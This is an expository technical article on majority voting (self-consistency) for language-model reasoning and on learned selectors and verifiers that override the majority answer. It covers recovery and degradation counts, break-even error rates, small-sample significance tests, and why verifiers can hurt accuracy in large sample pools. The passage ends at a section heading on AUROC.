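# Overriding the majority answer with a learned selector: recoveries, degradations and support guards

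## Majority answers, selectors and the room for improvement

A language model writes text by drawing each word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution, so it can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples a model many times on one question and returns the most common answer. This raises accuracy on many reasoning tasks without further training, but it also discards some right answers, because a model sometimes reaches the right answer in only a minority of its samples. A *selector* is a second component that examines the samples and may return a different answer from the one that won the vote. It can recover right answers that lost the vote, but it may also override a majority answer that was right.

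### Sampling and counting

Before 2022, language models usually answered questions by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at every step and so yields a single solution. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, prompted models to write out their reasoning, sampled 40 solutions per question and returned the most frequent final answer. With Google's PaLM-540B, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability that the model assigned to the solution gave 74.1%, no better than plain counting, because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions. These probabilities were therefore a poor guide to which solution to trust, which is one reason other researchers had trained separate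 components to choose among solutions.

Counting votes requires a rule for when two answers are the same. Otherwise, 1/2 and 0.5 would count as different answers and split the vote. In *ARBITER*, a study of majority votes that go wrong, Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) reduce GSM8K answers to a standard numeric string, compare option letters on multiple-choice questions, and check algebraic expressions for equivalence on competition mathematics. Free-text answers are even harder to compare, so Wang and colleagues limited their method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers.

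An invented example illustrates the terms. A train ticket costs 40 euros, and its price rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. The question is what the ticket costs now, and the right answer is 38.40 euros. Suppose a model answers this question 24 times, as follows.

| Answer | Samples | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11 | treating the two changes as cancelling out |
| 38.40 | 7 | correct working |
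| 48 | 4 | forgetting the fall |
| 32 | 1 | forgetting the rise |
| 41.60 | 1 | an arithmetic slip |

These 24 answers are the *pool*. The *majority answer* is 40, even though fewer than half of the samples give it, and the other four answers are its *challengers*. The *support* of an answer is the number or share of samples that give it, so 40 has 11 votes (46%) and 38.40 has 7 (29%). The *vote margin* is the gap in support between the top two answers, here 4 votes, or 17% of the pool. This question is a *wrong majority* because the right answer is in the pool but is not the majority answer.

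A selector that returns anything other than 40 makes an *override*. An override to 38.40 is a *recovery*, while an override to 48 replaces one wrong answer with another and leaves accuracy unchanged. Suppose instead that the price rose by 8 euros and then fell by 8 euros, with the same votes. Then 40 would be right, and an override to 38.40 would be a *degradation*. A selector's *net gain* is its number of recoveries minus its number of degradations over a whole benchmark. *Oracle headroom* is the accuracy that a perfect selector would add on the same pools by returning the right answer whenever at least one sample contains it.

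A *support guard* is any rule that uses the vote counts to decide whether an override is allowed. One type is the *support floor*, which requires the replacement answer to have a minimum number of votes. A floor of six votes would let 38.40 replace 40 but would block 48, 32 and 41.60. Another type is the *margin gate*, which allows overrides only when the vote is close. A gate at 20% would allow an override here, but a gate at 10% would keep the answer at 40.

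### Scattered errors and shared errors

Voting works because reasoning can go wrong in many ways, which usually lead to different answers. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct lines of reasoning agree on their final answer more often than incorrect ones do. The right answer can win with fewer than half the votes. In the ticket example, 38.40 would have won with its seven votes if the 17 wrong samples had spread over a dozen values, with no more than four on any one.

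In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small open model, for each of the 500 competition problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. Voting found the right answer on 45% of the problems, but more than half of the samples were right on only 20%. So on more than half of the problems that voting got right, most samples were wrong and no wrong answer was more common than the right one.

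The vote gets the ticket question wrong because 11 samples make the same tempting mistake, and more sampling will not fix it. Let p(a) be the probability that a single sample ends in answer a. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the vote converges to p(a), so the vote settles on the answer with the highest p(a). Accuracy on a benchmark then converges to the fraction of questions whose most probable answer is right, a limit that Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling. On a question where the most probable answer is wrong, the vote's chance of being right falls towards zero as samples are added. But if each of n samples has probability p of being right, the chance that the pool contains the right answer is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which rises towards one. Take p = 7/24 for the ticket question. One sample is right 29% of the time and a pool of 24 contains the right answer more than 99.9%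 of the time, yet a large enough vote will almost never return it.

The measured gaps between majority accuracy and the share of problems with a right answer in the pool are wide. On MATH-500, the Llama-3.2-1B vote levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples, while the share of problems with a right answer somewhere in the pool reached 88%. On GSM8K, with 10,000 samples per problem from the larger Llama-3-8B, the vote stopped at 87%, although every problem had a right answer in its pool. Cai and colleagues likewise found no benefit on GSM8K from raising the number of samples from 24 to 56. Majority accuracy fell from 94.54% to 94.39% for Qwen3-4B and from 96.13% to 95.75% for Phi-4, and did not change for Llama-3.1-8B. Polling different models does not guarantee that their errors will differ, either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question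 chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### What each kind of selector reads

If more votes cannot determine which answer is correct, a selector must use information that the vote counts don't contain. Selectors take different inputs, and the most important difference for support guards is whether those inputs include the vote counts.

A trained verifier usually does not take into account how many sampled solutions reach the same answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the paper that introduced GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a fine-tuned GPT-3 model and labelled each by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to read a problem and one solution and output the probability that the solution is correct. At test time, they used the verifier to score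 100 new solutions separately and chose the one with the highest score. Because each score depends only on the problem and one solution, an answer with a single vote can beat an answer with 99. The labels are also slightly inaccurate, since a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning counts as correct. Cobbe and colleagues also tried a variant that takes a vote among the top-ranked solutions after scoring.

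A reranker over answer groups scores each distinct answer instead of each solution. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, describe one built from decision trees and five features. One feature is the answer's support divided by that of the majority answer, which for 38.40 in the ticket pool would be 7/11, or 0.64. The others are:

- the length of the answer;
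- its distance in meaning from the vote-weighted centre of all the answers;
- how well the weakest step of its solutions fits with the rest;
- how many intermediate stages those solutions have in common.

This selector uses the vote counts through more than one feature. On MATH-500, removing either the support ratio or the shared-stages feature alone made almost no difference, but removing both cut accuracy by 5.7%. The likely reason is that the number of shared stages is summed over all of an answer's solutions, so it tends to grow with the answer's support, and either feature can substitute for the other. With 99 samples from Llama-3.1-8B, the reranker beat plain voting by a relative 3.6% on MATH-500 and 8.0% on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step factual questions.

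However, vote counts are not always informative to a selector that receives them as input. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to decide when to overturn the majority vote of three different models that had debated a question. Its 22 features include the vote margin, but they applied it only to two-against-one splits. The margin there is always one vote, so it does not help distinguish between cases. The classifier has to rely on how the debate went, such as whether the dissenter kept bringing new arguments.

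A prompted judge is an ordinary language model that receives all the responses in one prompt and is instructed to choose among them. It needs no training. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) instructs the judge to pick the most consistent response. The prompt contains no tally, though the judge could in principle count the repeats. Because the method doesn't require exact matches, it is useful for summaries and other free text, where no two responses are worded identically. A judge instructed to pick the most consistent response will mostly pick the majority answer, while an instruction to pick the *correct* response gives it much more reason to override the vote.

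Unlike a selector, an aggregator writes its own answer. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to read a problem and eight full solutions, then produce a final solution. The prompt includes a warning that any, all or none of the solutions may be correct and, again, no tally of the answers. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward of one for a correct final answer and zero otherwise. To teach the model to recover correct minority answers, they kept every set of solutions in the training data whose majority answer was wrong and added only half as many sets whose majority answer was right.

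An aggregator writes its own answer instead of choosing a sample, so it can return an answer that no sample gave. It could therefore beat a perfect selector, but it could also answer a question wrongly when all eight sampled solutions were right. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, single solutions from Qwen3-1.7B were right 35.7% of the time. Majority voting reached 45.9% and the aggregator reached 50.0%, while a perfect selector choosing among the eight solutions would have reached 61.4%.

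### How much a perfect selector would add

The case for overriding the majority answer depends on gaps like that last one. Cai and colleagues measured them for three open models, drawing 24 samples per question on GSM8K, MATH-500 and the high-school mathematics questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The table gives the accuracy of the majority answer and of two hypothetical selectors. One always makes the best choice between the two answers with the most votes, and the other always makes the best choice among the top five.

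| Model | Benchmark (questions) | Majority answer | Best of top two | Best of top five | Questions gained, top two / top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K (1,319) | 91.81% | 95.68% | 97.42% | 51 / 74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU maths (270) | 78.52% | 91.11% | 98.15% | 34 / 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 (500) | 51.60% | 60.80% | 66.20% | 46 / 73 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K (1,319) | 94.54% | 97.27% | 98.26% | 36 / 49 |
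| Qwen3-4B | MMLU maths (270) | 94.81% | 96.30% | 96.30% | 4 / 4 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 (500) | 69.20% | 76.60% | 78.40% | 37 / 46 |
| Phi-4 | GSM8K (1,319) | 96.13% | 97.95% | 98.79% | 24 / 35 |
| Phi-4 | MMLU maths (270) | 92.59% | 98.15% | 98.89% | 15 / 17 |
| Phi-4 | MATH-500 (500) | 73.00% | 78.20% | 81.40% | 26 / 42 |

Choosing perfectly between the majority answer and the runner-up would remove half of the remaining errors for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K and add more than twelve percentage points to accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on the MMLU questions. Across the nine rows, the top-five selector would gain 393 questions, and the runner-up is the correct answer in 273 of them.

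But these selectors work by looking at the answer key. Cai and colleagues call the result a diagnostic ceiling, and it does not predict what a real selector will achieve. For example, if a model guesses blindly on multiple-choice questions with four options, its majority answer is right a quarter of the time, and one of its top two answers is right half of the time. That leaves 25 points of headroom, but a selector that has only the guesses to go on could not capture any of it. Some of the large MMLU gap for Llama-3.1-8B may be headroom of this kind.

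Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*. They separate coverage (a good candidate is present) from identifiability (the available evidence distinguishes it from the bad ones). In their construction, all but one of a large number of possible candidates are good, and the generator samples uniformly from all of them regardless of which one is bad. Nearly every sample is therefore good, but the samples don't indicate which candidate is bad, so drawing more of them does not help a selector that has no other information.

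How much of the possible gain over a single attempt a selector captures varies widely. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested theirs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks. With GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model, a single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and at least one of eight attempts solved 79.0%. The selector's choice among the eight solved 76.4%, capturing about 78% of the possible gain. With a fixed pool of attempts from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, the selector captured only 24%. Giving it more information about the code repository raised that to 40% with the same pool.

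Headroom also doesn't account for the correct majority answers that a selector can overturn. In the Qwen3-4B run on GSM8K, the majority answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 36 questions, while the majority answer was right and the runner-up wrong on 680 others. Cai and colleagues' main method had a net gain of four questions on that benchmark.

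## Recoveries, degradations and the break-even point

A net gain of four questions could come from a selector with four recoveries and no degradations, or from one with 100 recoveries and 96 degradations. The second selector changes far more answers for the same gain, and a slightly different set of questions could easily turn that gain into a loss. To count recoveries and degradations separately, an evaluator grades both the majority answer and the selector's answer on every question.

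### The override ledger

The table below gives these marks for Cai and colleagues' main method, run with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. The counts follow from their reported accuracy and override totals.

| | Selector right | Selector wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer right | 1,242 | 5 (degradations) | 1,247 |
| Majority answer wrong | 9 (recoveries) | 63 | 72 |
| Total | 1,251 | 68 | 1,319 |

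Each recovery adds one right answer and each degradation removes one, while the other two cells make no difference. Therefore

change in accuracy = (recoveries − degradations) / number of questions.

Here that is (9 − 5)/1,319, or 0.30 percentage points.

Of the selector's 16 overrides, 14 were recoveries or degradations. The other two replaced one wrong answer with another, so those questions are among the 63 in the bottom row that stayed wrong. Wrong-to-wrong changes can be common. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, they made up 21 of the 44 overrides. If an override replaces one right answer with another on a question that has only one, the rule for matching answers has probably failed.

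Accuracy before and after is not enough to fill in the table. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, shows this with published results for GPT-4, which reviewed its own answers to 200 GSM8K problems and went from 191 right to 183. The loss of eight is the number of degradations minus the number of recoveries. Nine answers were wrong at the start, so the review could have corrected from zero to nine of them and broken from eight to 17 right ones. In another run, the procedure used the answer key to leave right answers unchanged, and the score rose from 191 to 195. Degradations were impossible in that run, so there were exactly four recoveries.

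### The break-even error rate

Rates make it easier to compare benchmarks of different sizes. Let p be the share of questions on which the majority answer is wrong, including those where no sample was right. Let r be the share of these wrong answers that the selector repairs (the recovery rate), and d the share of right majority answers that it breaks (the degradation rate). Out of N questions, the majority answer is wrong on pN and right on (1 − p)N. The selector therefore makes r·pN recoveries and d·(1 − p)N degradations. Dividing the difference by N gives

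change in accuracy = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

This is positive when p·r is greater than d − p·d, which rearranges to p·(r + d) > d. Overriding therefore pays only if

p > d / (r + d).

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) uses this threshold for critics that interrupt an agent partway through a task, but the arithmetic holds for any before-and-after comparison. In the Qwen3-4B run, r is 12.5% and d is 0.4%, so the threshold is 3.1%, which is below the run's p of 5.5%. With the same r and d, the method would do net harm to a model whose majority answers were wrong only 2% of the time.

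Reitich writes the same condition as r > d(1 − p)/p, where p is the starting error rate. The multiplier on d is 3 when the starting accuracy is 75% and 19 when it is 95%. So at 95%, a selector that breaks more than one in 19 right answers does net harm even if it repairs every wrong one.

The starting accuracy can matter more than the selector's rates. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked open models to reconsider their answers without new information and compared each revision with the initial answer. Two results had the same recovery rate but opposite outcomes.

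| | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Initial error rate p | 10.7% | 82.6% |
| Recovery rate r | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Degradation rate d | 5.4% | 19.1% |
| Break-even error rate d/(r + d) | 13.5% | 35.3% |
| Recoveries / degradations | 122 / 159 | 381 / 44 |
| Change in accuracy | −1.1 points | +25.5 points |

The smaller model changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often and still gained, because few of its initial answers were right. Much of its 82.6% error rate must come from Zhang's set-up, since in Cai and colleagues' tests the same model was right 85% of the time in a single ordinary attempt. Some of the 25.5-point gain therefore probably made up for a handicap in the initial prompt or scoring.

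The formula is exact for the questions that supplied the rates, but it is less reliable as a forecast. Reitich had Qwen 2.5 choose among four answers that Llama 3.2 had given to each of 200 GSM8K questions. The baseline was the first of the four, which also came first in the prompt. Shuffling the order raised recoveries from 13 to 18 and degradations from two to 12, so the net gain fell from 11 to six. Both conditions used the same judge, instruction and candidate answers.

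The rates also vary with the questions. In a larger test with two answers per question, the same judge raised accuracy from 71.8% to 74.0%. With a recovery rate of about 12% and a degradation rate of about 1.6%, it would break even if the baseline were wrong on 12% of questions, far below the actual 28%. But on the 134 questions with six or more sentences, where the baseline was wrong 46% of the time, the judge caused a net loss of three correct answers. This is weak evidence, because the loss is small and Reitich chose to group by sentence count only after trying six features. Still, overriding may not raise accuracy where the baseline is often wrong, because the selector may also be worse on those questions.

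Reitich measured how much this matters for prediction in a separate experiment on synthetic arithmetic. One model solved problems again after reading another model's solution, and Reitich used the rates from one sample to predict accuracy on a fresh one. The average error was 0.8 points when both samples had the same mix of difficulty levels. It rose to 7.1 points when the fresh sample was reweighted to a single level. Using separate rates for each level reduced that error to 3.8 points.

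### When a degradation costs more than a recovery is worth

Accuracy gives recoveries and degradations equal weight, but a user may not. Someone who has already acted on a right answer, for example, may lose more from a change than someone else gains from a repair. If a degradation costs c times as much as a recovery is worth, the average value of overriding is p·r − c·(1 − p)·d per question, and the condition becomes

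p > c·d / (r + c·d).

To be worthwhile, a run must have more than c recoveries for every degradation. The Qwen3-4B run had nine recoveries and five degradations, so it meets this condition only if c is below 1.8. At c = 2, the break-even error rate rises from 3.1% to 6.0%, above the model's actual 5.5%. Zhang gives a similar formula with an extra term for the compute used by the revision, but evaluates only the case where c is 1 and that term is zero.

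The same weighting applies to a single override. Suppose either the majority answer or the challenger is right, and let q be the probability that the challenger is right. Overriding has an expected gain of q and an expected loss of c·(1 − q), so it is worthwhile when q > c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% for c = 1 and 75% for c = 3. If both answers might be wrong, the challenger's probability of being right must exceed c times that of the majority answer.

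Medical decision analysis uses the same reasoning to decide whom to treat. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that treating every patient whose risk of disease is at least 5% implies that an untreated disease is 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. A doctor may act on a small probability because failing to treat is the worse mistake. When c is above 1, an unnecessary override is worse than a missed one, so overriding requires a probability above 50%.

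### Thirty-six chances to help and 680 to harm

Cai and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-4B on GSM8K show how accurate a selector has to be when the majority answer is usually right. Switching to the runner-up would be a recovery on 36 questions and a degradation on 680. Their selector, a graph neural network that scores groups of answers using the connections between them, did net harm at every override budget they tested.

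Take a selector that chooses between the majority answer and the runner-up and is right with probability a on both kinds of question. On average it makes 36a recoveries and 680(1 − a) degradations. It breaks even when

36a = 680(1 − a), which gives a = 680/716 ≈ 95.0%.

| Selector's accuracy on the 716 questions | Expected recoveries | Expected degradations | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
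| 90% | 32.4 | 68.0 | −35.6 |
| 95% | 34.2 | 34.0 | +0.2 |
| 97.5% | 35.1 | 17.0 | +18.1 |
| 99% | 35.6 | 6.8 | +28.8 |

The break-even figure is the accuracy of the majority answer on these 716 questions. A selector that is right 90% of the time loses about 36 answers because it is less accurate than the vote. A selector must be right about 97.5% of the time to capture half of the headroom. If each degradation counts twice as much as a recovery, the break-even accuracy rises to 97.4%.

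A selector's accuracy can differ between the two kinds of question. Cai and colleagues' main method was right on 25% of the questions where an override would help, recovering nine of 36 answers, and on 99.3% of those where it would harm, leaving 675 of 680 right answers in place. A selector that overrides more often has little room for error. Even if it recovered all 36 answers, it would only break even with 36 degradations, so it would have to be right on more than 94.7% of the 680 questions to have any net gain.

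### Five measures that are easy to confuse

Evaluations of selectors report several percentages that sound alike but have different denominators:

- Override precision is the share of overrides that are recoveries.
- The recovery rate is the share of wrong majority answers that the selector repairs.
- The degradation rate is the share of right majority answers that it breaks.
- Accuracy on contested questions is the share of right choices where one candidate is right and the other wrong.
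- The share of headroom recovered is the net gain divided by the number of questions that a perfect selector would gain.

Cai and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K show how far these can diverge. Their main method adds evidence from new solutions to the original votes. They also tried five replacements, which discard the original votes and return the most common answer among new solutions. In three of them, the model stated what the question was asking before solving it, and the prompts and sampling became more varied from one version to the next. In the fourth, the panel version, the model first compared two interpretations of the question. In the fifth, the guided version, it started from one suggested interpretation.

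| Method | Overrides | Recoveries / degradations | Net gain | Override precision | Recovery rate | Degradation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 16 | 9 / 5 | +4 | 56% | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| New vote, one style | 34 | 15 / 11 | +4 | 44% | 20.8% | 0.9% |
| New vote, balanced styles | 48 | 16 / 19 | −3 | 33% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| New vote, varied styles and temperatures | 61 | 19 / 30 | −11 | 31% | 26.4% | 2.4% |
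| Panel | 172 | 16 / 131 | −115 | 9% | 22.2% | 10.5% |
| Guided | 215 | 6 / 176 | −170 | 3% | 8.3% | 14.1% |

The method with the highest recovery rate had a net loss of 11 right answers. It corrected 26.4% of the 72 wrong majority answers, or 19, which is more than twice as many as the main method corrected. Its degradation rate was only 2.4%, but with 1,247 right majority answers, that meant losing 30. A low degradation rate also doesn't show that a selector is good, since a selector that never overrides the majority has a rate of zero.

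Override precision can be misleading because it counts wrong-to-wrong changes. With Phi-4 on MATH-500, only five of the main method's 22 overrides were recoveries, a precision of 23%. It still had a net gain of one, because 13 of the others replaced one wrong answer with another and only four were degradations. The balanced-styles method in the table had a higher precision, 33%, but a net loss. Leaving wrong-to-wrong changes out of the denominator solves this problem, because the net gain is positive exactly when recoveries make up more than half of the remaining overrides.

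A selector's accuracy on contested questions is only meaningful when compared with the accuracy of the default choice. In a small test by Vasudev and colleagues, a critic chose between one successful and one unsuccessful attempt at each task, so random choice would be right half the time. For one model, GLM-4.7, the critic chose correctly on seven of 11 tasks, and accuracy rose by 1.5 points. But on Cai and colleagues' 716 questions, where the majority answer is already right 95% of the time, a selector with the same 64% accuracy would get about 224 fewer questions right than the majority answer does. Cai and colleagues' main method was right on 95.5%.

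Gains on a selected set of hard questions also shrink when the rest of the benchmark is included. Cai and colleagues showed the model the candidate answers without the reasoning for 119 questions on which the challengers had relatively strong support. Accuracy rose from 64.7% to 70.6%, a gain of seven correct answers. This would add about half a percentage point on the full GSM8K test if every other answer stayed the same.

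The share of headroom recovered depends on which ceiling is used. With Llama-3.1-8B on the MMLU mathematics questions, the main method made nine recoveries and five degradations, a net gain of four. That is 12% of the 34 questions recoverable from the top two answers, or 8% of the 53 recoverable from the top five. Counting recoveries without subtracting degradations would give 26% of the top-two headroom. The paper's abstract gives the share as about 22% and the final accuracy as about 82.5%, although the results table gives 80.0% for the main method. The abstract may refer to a variant that also uses the model's internal activations, which added one to three points on this benchmark.

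### Testing small counts

Nine recoveries and five degradations could easily arise by chance. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, measures how easily. It uses only the 14 questions on which either the majority answer or the selector's answer is right, but not both. If the selector has no effect on accuracy on average, each of these questions is equally likely to be a recovery or a degradation.

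The exact version of the test is equivalent to a sign test on the 14 questions and adds up binomial probabilities. The chance of nine or more heads in 14 fair coin tosses is 3,473/16,384, or 21.2%. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of 0.42 (unrelated to the error rate p above). A selector with no real effect would produce a split at least this uneven in 42% of such comparisons.

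A smaller sample can provide stronger evidence if the split is more uneven. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a repair method fixes eight of 20 answers and breaks one. The exact two-sided p-value is 20/512, or about 0.04. The 11 questions on which both methods agree do not affect the test, but they count in the denominator of the accuracy change, which is 7/20, or 35 percentage points.

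Statisticians disagree about which version of McNemar's test to use for small counts. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions at a 5% significance level in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. The exact test gave a false positive only 2.0% of the time on average, and this strictness makes it miss more real effects. The paper recommends the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided exact p-value. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in these scenarios. For nine against five, the mid-p value is 0.30 and the exact p-value is 0.42, so neither version finds a significant difference.

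The choice matters more in borderline cases. The table lists the results of Cai and colleagues' main method for all nine model-benchmark pairs, with exact p-values calculated from their counts.

| Model | Benchmark | Overrides | Recoveries | Degradations | Wrong to wrong | Exact two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 35 | 20 | 9 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU maths | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 0.42 |
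| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 44 | 19 | 4 | 21 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 16 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU maths | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | GSM8K | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Phi-4 | MMLU maths | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4 | MATH-500 | 22 | 5 | 4 | 13 | 1.00 |

The result for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K narrowly misses significance at the 5% level with the exact test but reaches it with the mid-p version (p = 0.04). With nine tests, a strict correction for multiple comparisons requires a p-value below 0.05/9, or about 0.006, and only the result for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 meets that threshold.

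The benchmarks behind the other eight results may be too small to reveal an effect, so these results do not show that the method has none. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a formula for the number of questions needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size at the 5% level. For Qwen3-4B's nine recoveries and five degradations on GSM8K, the formula gives about 9,000 questions, nearly seven times the size of the GSM8K test set.

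These p-values are also valid only if the selector's rules were fixed before anyone checked the answers. In an earlier experiment, Cai and colleagues found a setting with six recoveries and no degradations, which would give an exact p-value of 0.03. But they chose that setting by comparing the accuracy of many settings on the test questions, so they describe the result as exploratory.

### Results that reuse the same questions

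The nine rows total 78 recoveries and 35 degradations, and an exact test on these totals gives a p-value below 0.0001. The test treats all 113 changes as independent, but the three models answered the same 2,089 questions. A question with misleading wording could cause a degradation for all three models, and the test would count it as three separate pieces of evidence.

Repeated runs of one model have the same problem. Cai and colleagues ran a variant of their method on GSM8K three times with Qwen3-4B, changing only the random seed. The runs produced 12 recoveries and 6 degradations, 16 and 7, and 11 and 6. None of the three differences is significant at the 5% level, with exact p-values of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.33. The three runs combined have 39 recoveries and 19 degradations, with a p-value of about 0.01. They show that the gain does not depend on one lucky seed, but they are much weaker evidence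 about whether it would carry over to new questions.

The design effect, a standard correction, shows how much difference this can make. Kotawala gives it as 1 + (m − 1)·ρ, where m is the number of results in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. Each question here has three results, so m is 3. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 2, and the three runs would provide only as much information as 1.5 independent runs. The p-value for the combined result would rise from about 0.01 to about 0.06.

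Different questions can also be related, for instance when they share a subject. In Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, a reliable comparison of one pair of models seemed to require only 432 questions. Allowing for the correlation within subjects raised this to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

An evaluator can treat each question as one unit, however many models or seeds have answered it, to avoid counting the same evidence repeatedly. A bootstrap test does this by drawing questions at random with replacement, keeping all the results for each question together, and recalculating the net gain thousands of times. If the gain is often zero or negative in these resamples, the original result may depend on a few questions on which the selector happened to do well.

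## Why an accurate verifier can still make harmful overrides

A verifier can recognise most wrong solutions and still lower accuracy when it overrides the majority answer. In a large pool, one overrated solution is enough to cause a wrong override. A verifier may also have high average accuracy because it can tell easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question. Some scores contain almost no information about correctness.

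### Picking the highest score

Suppose a model solves a question correctly in 60% of its samples, and a verifier scores each solution separately. The verifier scores every right solution 0.80. It scores most wrong solutions 0.30, but overrates one in 50 at 0.95. A right solution therefore outscores a wrong one in 98% of comparisons. But a selector that returns the highest-scoring solution will be wrong whenever the samples include an overrated one.

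A sample is wrong and overrated with probability 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008, and wrong with a score of 0.30 with probability 0.392. The selector is right if a pool of n samples contains at least one right sample and no overrated ones, which has probability 0.992ⁿ − 0.392ⁿ. The table compares this probability with that of a majority vote being right in the worst case for voting, where all the wrong samples give the same answer.

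| Samples | Pool contains an overrated solution | Highest score is right | Majority answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 95.1% | 68.3% |
| 25 | 18.2% | 81.8% | 84.6% |
| 100 | 55.2% | 44.8% | 97.8% |
| 400 | 96.0% | 4.0% | over 99.9% |

The verifier is far better than the majority vote with five samples, but with 100 it selects a wrong answer more than half of the time. Nearly all of these errors are degradations, in which the verifier replaces a correct majority answer. The verifier is no less accurate on each solution, but a larger pool is more likely to contain one that it scores too highly. The vote is safer with 100 samples because it counts each solution only once, regardless of its score.

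Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar decline on GSM8K in 2021. Accuracy with their six-billion-parameter verifier rose as they increased the number of solutions per problem to 400, then started to fall. They suggest that a wider search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". Their usual 100 solutions gave most of the benefit with moderate computation. Taking a vote among several top-ranked solutions raised accuracy further. This worked best with the top three to five solutions out of 100, and with about the top 30 out of 3,200.

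Later work found that the turning point depends heavily on the verifier. *V-STaR* (2024) compared two verifiers trained on the same data. The one that learned to label single solutions as right or wrong could not search effectively through more than four candidates on GSM8K. The other, which learned from pairs of right and wrong solutions, was far better than majority voting with up to 64 candidates, and its lead shrank slightly after that. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that when verifiers chose which partial solutions to continue, their selections became less reliable as the number of candidates grew, and repeated sampling without a verifier eventually did better.

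Verifiers that only pass or fail a solution, such as software tests, have a similar limit. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied systems that keep sampling until a solution passes. More sampling does not make a wrong solution less likely to pass, so accuracy has a ceiling however many samples are drawn. When wrong answers carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

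A pass is also weaker evidence on questions that the model rarely solves. Let α be the probability that a sample is right, ε the probability that a wrong one passes, and ρ the share of all samples that pass. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the probability that a passing solution is wrong as

(1 − α)·ε / ρ.

Suppose a verifier passes every right solution and 2% of wrong ones. Only 1.3% of the passing solutions are wrong if 60% of the samples are right, but 66% are wrong if 1% of the samples are right. A selector has the most to gain on questions where the right answer is rare, but its approvals are least reliable there.

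Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured the effect of verifier errors using 512 GSM8K questions with 32 samples each from OLMo-2 1B, a very small open model. The verifier checked each sample against the answer key, and Hou introduced errors by reversing a fixed share of its verdicts at random.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One sample | 20.9% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
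| Verifier with no errors | 77.2% |
| Verifier with 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Verifier with 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| Verifier with 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% |

A verifier that is right about 70% of individual solutions therefore scored 17 points below the vote. Even a verifier with a 10% error rate passes about three of the 31 wrong samples on average when only one of 32 is right, and a random choice among the passing samples is then right only 27% of the time. If half of the samples are right, the choice is still wrong about 10% of the time, on a question that the vote would usually get right.

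Hou also used the verifier with a 10% error rate as a reward to train the model. In two runs, training kept 91% and 106% of the gain it achieved with a perfect verifier, while selection kept only 57%. Training averages over many verdicts, so random errors partly cancel, but a selector's answer depends on a single winning sample.

### What AUROC measures

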